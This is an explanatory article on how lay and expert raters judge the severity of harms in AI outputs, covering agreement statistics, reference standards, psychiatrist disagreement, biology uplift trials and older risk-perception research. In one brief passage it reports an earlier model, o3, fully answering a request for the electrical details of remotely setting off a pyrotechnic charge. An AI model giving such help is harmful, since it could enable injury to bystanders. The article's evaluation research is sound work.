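# How well non-expert raters judge the severity of harms from AI outputs

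## What a severity rating measures and how agreement is counted

A harm severity rating is a person's judgment of how bad the consequences of an AI system's output would be. In a basic version of the task, someone reads a user's question and a chatbot's reply, then rates the reply from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The rater is often a lay rater, meaning someone without training in the developer's safety rules or in the technical field that the reply concerns. A crowd rater is a lay rater who joined the study online. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) analysed crowd ratings of AI-generated images on this 0-to-4 scale. Other studies define each point on the scale. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) collected more than 82,000 ratings of chatbot replies on a five-point scale whose top point meant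 severe and possibly irreversible harm.

AI developers train models on such ratings, rewarding the kinds of reply that people judged harmless. They also use rated examples to build safety classifiers, programs that sort text into safe and unsafe without a human reader. In their red-team tests, testers try to draw harmful output from a model, and someone then has to judge whether each attempt worked. Online platforms order their moderation queues by severity so that staff see the worst items first. Whether a single number from 0 to 4 is good enough for these uses depends largely on how the rater understood the question.

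### Severity, likelihood and expected harm

The word "harmful" covers at least two quantities. Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. Likelihood is the probability that the output leads to the harm. Expected harm is severity, measured as a quantity such as deaths or money, multiplied by likelihood. Suppose a chatbot produces three replies, and the unit of severity is one day of illness for one person:

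| Reply | Severity (days of illness) | Likelihood | Expected harm (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice about a cold | 2 | 1 in 10 | 0.2 |
| Workable instructions for poisoning a canteen | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Vague remarks about poisoning a canteen | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |

The workable instructions and the vague remarks are equally severe, because the poisoning would be equally bad in either case. But the expected harm of the vague remarks is 1,000 times lower, which puts them below the bad advice about a cold. If raters are asked only "how harmful is this reply?", two who agree on all the facts could fairly give the vague remarks a 4 (mass poisoning is terrible) and a 0 (nobody could do it from this).

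Scales in use often mix severity with likelihood. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) had an AI model grade replies on a four-level harmfulness scale that combines the two. A reply is "negligible" if its worst case is mild or the harm is extremely unlikely, and "high" if its worst case is severe or a moderate harm is very likely. A reply with a tiny chance of causing severe harm therefore fits both the bottom level and the top one. Combining the two can also reduce agreement between raters. In the pilot for *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, even domain experts agreed poorly on a single overall score, apparently because they differed in how they weighed a reply's workability against the severity of its result.

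The alternative is to ask about likelihood and severity separately. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) uses one seven-point scale for the likelihood that a particular user comes to harm and another for the severity of that harm. Separate questions make the answers easier to interpret, but they do not by themselves make raters agree. In the evaluation of *Farsight* (2024), a tool that prompts designers to think about harms from the AI applications they are building, three of seven raters judged each of 895 distinct harms, rating separately whether it was likely and whether it was severe. Agreement was barely better than chance on likelihood (an average kappa, explained below, of 0.14) and slightly worse on severity (0.09).

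Severity also differs from offensiveness. Most of the damage from an insult comes from reading it, while a calm technical answer may help someone hurt people without offending anyone. Yuan and colleagues describe a request to o3, an earlier OpenAI model, for the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The request read like an engineering exercise, and o3 answered it in full.

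*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that tone is a poor guide to harm. The study examined 1,040 replies that two models gave under a red-team attack, and a human annotator judged 48 of them harmful. A classifier for toxic language flagged three replies, none of them among the 48, since most of the harmful ones gave instructions in ordinary wording. A loosely worded question can encourage lay raters to judge by tone too. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), reviewers judged how well an attacker had done at making the assistant "say something bad", a phrase that fits a slur at least as well as a recipe for explosives. The reviewers' agreement was low, though the wording may not be the reason.

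### Agreement, order and size

Someone checking a set of ratings can ask whether the raters agree with one another, whether they put the outputs in the right order, and whether they get the sizes right. Success on one is weak evidence of success on the others. Suppose three outputs would cause 1, 100 and 10,000 days of illness, and raters are asked to estimate those numbers. If two raters both answer 10,000, 100 and 1, they agree perfectly but have the order backwards. If both answer 1, 2 and 3, they agree perfectly and have the order right, but they understate the worst output more than 3,000-fold. If one answers 1, 100 and 10,000 and the other answers 10, 1,000 and 100,000, they disagree about every output, although both have the order right and the first also has the sizes right.

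Inter-rater reliability is agreement between raters beyond what chance would produce. Calibration is how closely people's ratings or probabilities match the true sizes or frequencies. For example, if a rater's probabilities are well calibrated, about one in ten of the outputs they give a 10% chance of causing harm will cause it. Reliability can be calculated from the ratings alone. Checking calibration, or whether raters put harms in the right order, requires a reference standard, which is an outside judgment or measured outcome to compare the lay ratings with.

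Calibration is hard to define on a 0-to-4 scale. The points have an order but no fixed distances between them, so a 4 is not four times as severe as a 1. Many people average such scores, although Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) hold in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that even an average is not meaningful.

Mishra and colleagues set two requirements for the order of a rater's scores. Each step up in score should bring a higher chance that the item really is a violation, and items above a given level of severity should get higher scores than items below it. They simulated 30 raters scoring 1,000 items to show that a rater can meet one requirement but fall short on the other. Simulated raters who shifted many of their scores downwards kept the steps in order but separated severe from mild items less well. Others gave 0 to every mild item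 and scattered the higher scores at random over the severe ones. They separated severe from mild items well enough, but a 4 from them indicated no greater severity than a 1, and ordinary rank correlations barely reflected the problem.

How much this matters depends on how the ratings are used. A moderation queue needs harms in the right order, and a safety classifier needs one cutoff in the right place. Training may need an accurate measure of how severe each harm is. Yuan and colleagues compute a model's reward by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, which runs from 1 for a reply that complies with the policy down to 0 for a severe violation. Automated graders supply those scores, but with human scores too, an error in the size of a harm would directly affect what the model learns.

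### The statistics of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same mark. It is easy to understand, but it overstates how consistently people judge, because some matches happen by chance. If two raters each mark 90% of replies harmless at random, without reading them, they will still agree on about 82%.

Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck. For two raters it is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

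where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that would arise if each rater kept their own overall rate of marking items severe but placed the marks at random. With a yes-or-no mark, and with $p_1$ and $p_2$ as the two raters' rates of "severe", $P_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. For longer scales there is a weighted version that gives partial credit for near misses. With the quadratic weights in the *Farsight* evaluation, a gap of two points counts four times as heavily as a gap of one.

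Fleiss's kappa measures agreement beyond chance among more than two raters. Different people may rate different items, so long as every item gets the same number of ratings. It does not account for the order of the scale, so a 0 against a 1 counts as the same disagreement as a 0 against a 4. Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for any number of raters, missing ratings and the distance between two scores, so it suits crowd work, where few people rate every item.

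The intraclass correlation treats ratings as numbers and measures the share of their variation that comes from real differences between the items, rather than from differences between raters or noise. It has several versions, and Geijer and colleagues insist that a result can't be interpreted unless the researchers report which one they used. If one rater always scores a point lower than another, the "consistency" version ignores the gap and the "agreement" version counts it as error. The analyst must also choose between the reliability of a single rater and that of a panel's average. By the standard formula, if a single rater's reliability is 0.25, the average of ten raters has a reliability of about 0.77. Both numbers are correct, but the 0.77 means only that another ten raters of the same kind would produce similar averages, not that those averages are accurate.

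The threshold for a good kappa value is mostly a convention. The usual labels come from the statisticians Landis and Koch: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted these divisions were arbitrary, and *AdversaBench* (2026), a red-teaming study, describes 0.6 to 0.8 as only moderate. A more serious problem, according to Geijer and colleagues, is that kappa depends on how common each label is, so its values can't be reliably compared across studies.

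### When severe outputs are rare

That dependence matters here because severe outputs are usually a small minority. Their share depends on the cutoff. Wan and colleagues took one AI judge's scores from 1 to 5 and found 4.6% of replies harmful with a cutoff of 3, but 1.3% when only a 5 counted. Suppose a developer has 1,000 outputs and counts a mark of 3 or 4 as "severe". The reference standard marks 10 outputs as severe. Lay raters mark 12, including 2 of the reference's 10.

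The lay raters therefore missed 8 severe outputs and raised 10 false alarms. They match the reference on the other 982, a raw agreement of 98.2%, and 980 of those are outputs that both rated not severe. Chance agreement is 0.010 × 0.012 + 0.990 × 0.988, or 0.97824, so kappa is (0.982 − 0.97824) / (1 − 0.97824), about 0.17. Recall, the share of the reference's severe outputs that the raters also marked severe, is 2 out of 10, or 20%.

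It helps to compare these raters with two other imaginary groups, one that never marks anything as severe and one that readily does. The table also includes AC1, statistician Kilem Gwet's alternative to kappa.

| Lay raters | Outputs marked severe | Severe outputs found | Raw agreement | AC1 | Kappa | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 12 | 2 of 10 | 98.2% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 20% |
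| Mark nothing | 0 | 0 of 10 | 99.0% | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Mark freely | 96 | 10 of 10 | 91.4% | 0.90 | 0.17 | 100% |

Raw agreement is highest for the raters who mark nothing and lowest for the free markers, who find all ten severe outputs. Kappa does distinguish the group that marks nothing, but it is 0.17 both for the raters in the worked example, who miss eight of the ten severe outputs, and for the free markers, who miss none. If a specialist is going to read whatever the lay raters mark, the free markers are clearly more useful, because the 96 outputs they mark include all ten severe ones. Kappa also depends on the proportion of severe outputs in the test set. If half the outputs were severe and the rates of hits and false alarms stayed the same, kappa would be about 0.19 for the raters in the worked example and 0.91 for the free markers.

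Some statisticians call a low kappa alongside high raw agreement a paradox, and regard it as a fault in kappa. *AdversaBench* explains that when one label dominates, chance agreement rises towards observed agreement, and kappa falls sharply even if the judges broadly agree on the hard cases. AC1 avoids this by estimating chance agreement differently. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that this estimate can never exceed 0.5. The complaint about kappa is partly fair, since the free markers get only 0.17 even though they find every severe output. But AC1 doesn't help someone who cares about the rare cases, because it is 0.98 for raters who miss most of them.

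Nor is a low coefficient always a quirk of rare labels. Ford and colleagues' annotators gave the lowest harm rating about 81% of the time to replies from GPT-4o and from Claude Sonnet 4.5 alike. AC2, the version of Gwet's measure for ordered scales, was about 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.96 for Claude. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for Claude. The share of harmless ratings can hardly explain a gap that wide. More likely, the annotators largely singled out the same GPT-4o replies as harmful and had trouble doing so for Claude's, where most of their disagreements were between neighbouring points of the scale. (The two panels were not identical, which may also have contributed.)

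Automated judges show the same gap between raw agreement and reliability. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, compared each AI judge's verdicts on the same replies in six languages. One judge's safety verdicts matched 98.67% of the time but had an alpha of 0.09.

Wan and colleagues' data come close to the worked example. Their eight automated evaluators were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 replies. The 112 on which they split included 39 of the 48 that the human annotator had called harmful, so nearly all the unanimous ratings were of replies the annotator had not called harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool matched the annotator on 92% of the replies, but flagging nothing would have matched on 95%. The tool's kappa was 0.21, and it caught 13 of the 48 harmful replies. High overall agreement can hide failure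 on the few outputs that matter most, so a figure such as "98% agreement" in a report on harm ratings is hard to interpret without knowing how many severe items there were and how many of them the raters found.

Estimating recall, the share of severe outputs that raters identify, requires a test with enough severe outputs. If raters identify two out of ten, recall is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 51%. A random sample of 1,000 outputs with only ten severe ones is therefore too small to distinguish raters who miss almost all severe outputs from raters who catch half. To tell them apart, a developer has to seek out severe examples to include in the test.

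## Choosing what to check lay ratings against

To measure how often lay raters miss severe outputs, a developer first needs a reference standard for which outputs are severe. The developer could use the judgments of policy specialists, who know the written safety rules, or of domain experts, such as psychiatrists or virologists. It could also measure what happens when people use the outputs, or ask a diverse sample of the public that includes the people an output affects. Each standard suits a different question, so a lay rating can be right by one and wrong by another.

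Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has drunk heavily every day for years and wants to stop. The chatbot congratulates him and urges him to give up completely that night. For someone who depends on alcohol, stopping suddenly can bring on dangerous seizures, but a lay rater who doesn't know this gives the reply a 0 (not harmful). Four imaginary checks of that 0 might turn out like this:

| Reference standard | Question | Finding | Was the 0 wrong? |
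|---|---|---|---|
| Policy specialists | Does the reply break the rules? | No: the policy forbids only encouragement to drink | No |
| Domain experts | Would the reply cause damage? | Yes: withdrawal could kill him | Yes |
| Measured outcomes | Did such replies cause damage? | Of 1,000 heavy drinkers who got one, 10 more went to hospital than in a comparison group | Yes, though most users came to no harm |
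| Diverse public | Is the reply unacceptable to those affected? | No: most of the panel find it kind | No |

If a company wants lay raters to enforce its rules, it makes sense to check their ratings against those of policy specialists. But the specialists' judgments are only as good as the rules. If the company later bans advice on giving up alcohol, the same rating of 0 becomes an error, even though the danger to the man has not changed.

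The public's judgment matters most for harms that depend largely on how people react, such as insults or degrading images. Experts may know nothing about such an image that its targets don't. DICES, a set of chatbot conversations, and DIVE, a set of AI-generated images, pair ratings from deliberately varied crowds with specialist labels. But a simple average can hide the ratings of the people who matter most. If 5% of a panel belong to the group that an image mocks, and they all rate it 4 while everyone else rates it 0, the mean is 0.2.

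Domain experts are the obvious judges of questions a vote can't settle, such as whether a recipe for poison works or whether a drinker will have a seizure. But their judgment is a usable standard only if it doesn't depend heavily on which expert the developer hires.

### How far psychiatrists agree

In mental health, how accurate lay ratings appear can depend a great deal on what they are checked against. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies. The researchers wrote prompts about problems ranging from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, and varied how severe the symptoms were and how openly the user described them. The replies came from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2, with 90 from each.

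The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going over the scales and comparing practice ratings. Each then independently scored every reply on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. Two factors were the severity and likelihood of potential harm. The other six concerned quality, including "boundaries" (how clearly the reply explained an AI's limits and advised professional help). Each factor was scored from 1 to 5, with 5 the best, so a 5 for severity meant no foreseeable harm and a 1 meant that death or irreversible harm was likely.

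| Factor | Intraclass correlation, one psychiatrist | Intraclass correlation, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
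| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Under the guideline the researchers followed, anything below 0.40 is poor, and no factor reached 0.40 for a single psychiatrist. Severity and likelihood scores also had a correlation of 0.91, so even specialists using separate scales hardly distinguished how bad a harm would be from how probable it was.

Alpha was negative for four factors, but the confidence interval excluded zero only for boundaries. A negative alpha means that two psychiatrists' scores for the same reply differed more than two scores picked at random from the pool. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that some raters scored replies low where others scored them high. But a consistent difference in strictness is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2, alpha is close to −1, although neither has ranked any reply above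 another. The boundaries scores looked rather like this. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 that Rater A scored 4.

In interviews afterwards, Rater C said that to score highly, a chatbot had to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. Rater A was content if a reply didn't pose as therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, Rater A looked first for anything that could hurt someone, Rater B worried that a safe but cold reply would put people off seeking help, and Rater C stressed the user's cultural background. Jafari and colleagues conclude that longer training or discussion would not settle such differences, because agreement would require someone to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy.

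Psychiatrists disagreed most on some of the most dangerous subjects. Their scores differed from their mean by an average of 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. The study's summary lists suicide and self-harm as the subjects with the most disagreement, although its figure for replies about hallucinations is slightly higher than either. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm. The gap between suicide and ADHD is small on a five-point scale, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.26 points.

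Clinical philosophy explains the boundary scores better than the harm scores. Jafari and colleagues say Rater C saw the most harm, citing an average severity score of 4.73. But a 5 on their printed rubric means no foreseeable harm, so either Rater C saw the least harm of the three or someone read the scale backwards. The other two averages, 4.32 and 3.94, were also near the harmless end. An intraclass correlation tends to be low when the items barely differ, so raters might well have agreed better on severity if more of the replies had been plainly dangerous.

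The study's most important limit is that it had only three raters, all psychiatrists trained in the United States. They can't represent their profession, let alone experts in general, and another three might have agreed much more or much less. Each rated each reply only once, so the ratings can't show whether a given score reflects a psychiatrist's settled view or ordinary inconsistency.

Clinicians in another study agreed much more closely. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users with varying suicide risk, with three clinicians rating each conversation. They filled in a form whose 30 specific items led to one of four categories on each of five aspects of safety. Alpha was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.82), compared with a pooled alpha of 0.15 across all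 eight factors in *Expert Evaluation*.

Much of this difference probably comes from the form. Its writers had already decided some of the questions that divided Jafari's psychiatrists. For instance, they classed a chatbot's failure to remind users that it is an AI as "suboptimal but low potential for harm", so a clinician with Rater C's views did not have to decide how serious it was. Bentley's raters were clinicians, but they were doing the work of policy specialists. An AI model using the same form agreed with the clinicians' majority ratings about as closely (an alpha of 0.81) as the clinicians agreed with one another. The conversations also varied more in how dangerous they were, and about 24% of the clinicians' ratings were "high potential for harm".

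Even so, the clinicians disagreed about 25% of the time, most often over whether to choose "best practice" or "high potential for harm". All six worked for Spring Health, whose staff ran the study, and they received feedback between batches, so outside clinicians might agree less. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) reports higher agreement, with weighted kappas of 0.94 to 0.96 among three psychiatrists who used a written four-level scale of suicide risk. However, they rated only 20 posts, which were written by users rather than AI.

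Raters still have to make some judgments when they use a detailed rubric. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' scores with an AI judge's on 30 simulated conversations with teenagers. Most of the disagreement was over whether a safety criterion applied to the conversation at all.

Jafari and colleagues call their result an existence proof that experts can disagree too much for their average to count as the truth, even in a careful study. That is a good reason to measure agreement before treating any expert panel as a standard, but it doesn't show that toxicologists would disagree as much about whether a dose is lethal. Toxicologists can appeal to measurements, whereas "there's no blood test for a good response", as Rater B put it. Psychiatrists have trouble agreeing about human patients too. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of a standard diagnostic manual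 in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. But agreement can also be poor in technical fields, as it was in the *SciHazard* pilot.

An unreliable standard also limits how well anyone can appear to do against it. Suppose each reply has a true severity and each psychiatrist's score is that value plus an independent error. With a reliability of 0.186, a rater who knew every true severity would correlate with a single psychiatrist at 0.43, the square root of the reliability, and with the average of all three at about 0.64. The real ceilings are probably somewhat higher, because the study used the "agreement" version of the intraclass correlation, which is lower when raters differ in strictness. A lay rater who correlated with a psychiatrist at only 0.2 might therefore be doing about as well as a second psychiatrist.

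### Measuring what people do with AI help

Researchers can avoid relying on opinion if they can measure the effects themselves. For dangerous knowledge, the relevant measure is harmful capability uplift, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with an AI model, beyond what search engines and other ordinary tools already allow. They express it as a ratio:

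$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model adds nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people do five times as well with it. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning in itself. The comparison group matters because an alarming reply may only repeat what anyone could quickly find online. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend testing the AI alone, to see whether people add anything to its answers or just pass them on.

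*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this kind, run in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. Researchers assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI models ran without safety classifiers. Staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks.

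Very few participants succeeded: four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a serious hindrance to a large benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% and 19%, respectively. They later calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated the ratio for a typical task at 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore decent evidence against an enormous effect in these conditions, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

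Hong and colleagues simplified some tasks and left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn against using the trial's result as a worst-case estimate. The models they tested are also well out of date. In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that bad advice from the models held people back, as did a lack of practical skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as successful at one planning step. The reanalysis found that only 29 of them had gone on to use a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 finished the task. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so someone who rates a current model's advice as more dangerous than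 the 2025 trial would suggest may well be right.

Whether a lay rating looks accurate can also depend on the task used to check it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on biology problems that they could solve at a computer (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). A lay rater who called the models' biology answers very useful to a novice would look right by this measure but alarmist by the laboratory trial.

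Even a precise trial would check ratings of individual replies only indirectly. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day for eight weeks, and comparing groups can't show which of those thousands of replies helped. Transcript analysis like Rodriguez and colleagues' is a more direct check, because it connects particular advice with what people did next. Uplift is also a measure of likelihood, not severity. It can show that AI helps more people complete a procedure, but not how many people would die if one of them used the product as a weapon.

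### Why catastrophes offer almost no outcomes

Developers can't collect outcomes in the usual way for catastrophic harms on the scale of mass death. No ethics board would allow a trial in which success meant a working weapon, and a developer can't release a model and wait to see whether a disaster follows.

A developer who waited would also learn very little for a long time. If an event has not occurred in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its probability is roughly $3/n$. To show that an output leads to catastrophe less than once in a million uses, the developer would need about three million uses without a catastrophe. Those uses would have to come from people similar to the rare few who want to cause one. Even then, the developer would have no measurement of how many people a catastrophe would have killed.

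Researchers therefore use safe proxy tasks, as Hong and colleagues did. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first checking that performance on a proxy predicts performance on other safe tasks that resemble it. This is sensible, but it leaves the final step from the safe task to the dangerous one untested. They also point out that a large trial takes months, while models change from week to week. They suggest predicting the uplift of new models from benchmark scores and saving human trials for spot checks, which would be faster but would add another inference.

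That leaves expert judgment, supported by proxy trials and the record of past epidemics and attacks. Experts have a much better basis than lay raters for estimating how a pathogen would spread. But Vaccaro and colleagues cite a report that found biosecurity specialists disagreed widely about how much AI adds to the overall danger. Experts and experienced forecasters had also expected 27% of the AI group in the Hong trial to finish. If lay raters and experts disagree about a catastrophic output, the disagreement is evidence about severity when the experts can point to data, but otherwise it may show only that the two groups guessed differently.

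### Matching the standard to the purpose

The best standard is one that could show that the decision the ratings will inform is a mistake. A company that uses lay raters to find breaches of its policy should check them against policy specialists. If it wants to know whether outputs would injure people, it should use measured outcomes where a safe and timely study exists, and otherwise several domain experts who score severity and likelihood separately and without conferring. If it is deciding what its users should have to tolerate, it should ask a varied sample of them and examine the ratings of the most affected groups separately. These groups may include people whom a purely professional panel leaves out. Jafari and colleagues mention patients, caregivers and peer supporters, who may judge a chatbot's reply differently from a psychiatrist. For catastrophic outputs, experts have to estimate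 severity, and uplift trials can provide partial evidence on likelihood.

Ratings that serve several purposes need a separate check for each purpose. Lay raters could find 95% of policy breaches and still miss half of the replies that toxicologists consider deadly, and a single accuracy figure would not show the difference.

When experts supply the standard, a developer should report how well the experts agree with one another alongside how well the lay raters agree with them. It should also separately count the replies on which the experts disagree. If two psychiatrists call a reply harmless and a third calls it dangerous, a lay rater who sides with the third has not clearly made a mistake, and a developer worried about missed harms may still want to send that reply for review.

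## What risk perception research found about lay and expert judgment

Psychologists were comparing lay and expert judgments of harm decades before people began rating chatbot outputs. The best-known studies came from Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein of Decision Research, a research company in Oregon. In these studies, which they called psychometric, people assigned numbers to the dangers of activities and technologies such as swimming, handguns and nuclear power. Death counts or estimates already existed for most of these hazards, so the researchers had a reference standard other than a panel's opinion.

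### Risk ratings and death counts

*Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) describes how four groups rated 30 hazards. Three were lay groups: members of the League of Women Voters (a US civic organisation), university students, and members of the Active Club, a service club for business and professional people. The fourth was a mixed group of 15 experts. According to *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009), the instructions asked about the risk of dying from each activity or technology across US society as a whole.

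Participants ranked the hazards by risk, gave the least risky one a 10, and rated the rest in proportion. A hazard that seemed 20 times as risky got a 200. The scale had no upper limit, so someone who thought motorcycles were 5,000 times as risky as the least risky hazard could rate them 50,000.

The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards. Some were counts of known victims, as for handguns and commercial aviation. Others, including the estimate for nuclear power, came from uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood. The correlations between each group's ratings and these estimates were:

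| Group | Correlation with annual deaths |
|---|---|
| Experts | 0.92 |
| League of Women Voters | 0.62 |
| Active Club | 0.56 |
| Students | 0.50 |

The experts' average ratings followed the death estimates so closely that the researchers concluded that experts treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. The experts considered surgery, swimming, X-rays and non-nuclear electric power riskier than the lay groups did, and nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing much less risky. The lay groups also differed from one another. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while the Active Club ranked it eighth.

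A high correlation doesn't mean that the estimated sizes were right. If the experts took "risk" to mean deaths and other people took it to mean something else, part of the gap between the correlations of 0.92 and 0.50 comes from how the groups understood the question.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and disaster

Lay people's own estimates of deaths in an average year did not explain their risk ratings, and the mismatch was most striking for nuclear power. If they too had meant deaths by "risk" and just had the wrong numbers in mind, their ratings should have matched those estimates.

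The researchers therefore asked how many times more deaths there would be in a disastrous year than in an average one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over 25% expected at least 100,000. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had concluded that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. It estimated the odds against such an accident in the coming year, with 100 reactors running, at about two million to one. Prompt deaths exclude later cancers, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the disagreement. *Rating the Risks* concludes that this potential for disaster explains much or all of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its death toll. It explains much less about the other hazards, since few of them can kill thousands at once.

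All four groups also rated the hazards on nine qualities, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how familiar it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at a gut level. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end on every quality. Raters judged X-rays, which also involve radiation, to be more familiar, more voluntary and much less dreaded. Many of the qualities were correlated, and a statistical analysis reduced the nine to two dimensions, roughly how unfamiliar a hazard is and how dreaded and deadly it is.

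Four things together predicted the League members' and students' risk ratings almost perfectly, with a multiple correlation of 0.95: their estimates of deaths in a normal year, their disaster multipliers, their ratings of dread, and their ratings of how likely a mishap was to be fatal. The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine qualities, even though the experts had described the hazards much as the other groups did. They too saw nuclear power as dreaded and potentially catastrophic, but they didn't count this as part of its risk.

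The 0.95 is a little less impressive than it sounds because it describes group averages, which leave out a lot of variation between people, and combines four predictors to explain only 30 ratings. It also can't show which judgment came first. People may rate nuclear power as risky because they dread it, or report dread because they have already decided it is risky.

### Estimating how many people die

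Asking people about numbers of deaths, rather than asking them to rate risk, avoids arguments about what "risk" means. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people about 41 causes of death in the United States, from botulism to heart disease.

In one experiment, 111 students and 77 League members compared 106 pairs of causes of death. For each pair, they chose the one they thought killed more people and estimated how many times more. The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%. They could usually pick the bigger killer if it caused at least twice as many deaths as the other, but they often failed when the difference was smaller. They also missed some much larger differences. Lightning killed 52 times as many people as botulism, but only 37% of the students and 45% of the League members chose lightning.

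In another experiment, people estimated the annual deaths from each cause directly. One group learned beforehand that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. These are some of the average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of extreme answers):

| Cause | Recorded deaths per year | Estimate by group told of 50,000 road deaths | Estimate by group told of 1,000 electrocutions |
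|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 3,691 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 21,503 |

Both groups overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Heart disease killed over 350,000 times as many people as botulism, but the first group's estimates imply a ratio of only 68, and the second group's a ratio of 244. Both groups were much better at ranking the causes than at estimating how many people each one killed. On a logarithmic scale, their average estimates had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true figures. Lichtenstein and colleagues warn that this correlation is less impressive than it seems, because the death tolls differed so enormously. Someone who knows little more than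 that botulism and lightning kill far fewer people than cancer will still get a high correlation.

The compression resembles scope insensitivity, the tendency for judgments to rise far less than the number of people harmed, but here people misjudged the number itself. When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students how much more common one English word was than another, the students' ratios rose roughly in step with the true ones, so a reluctance to write large numbers can't alone explain the compression. A lack of representative experience is a likelier cause, because people see thousands of words a day but hear of relatively few deaths.

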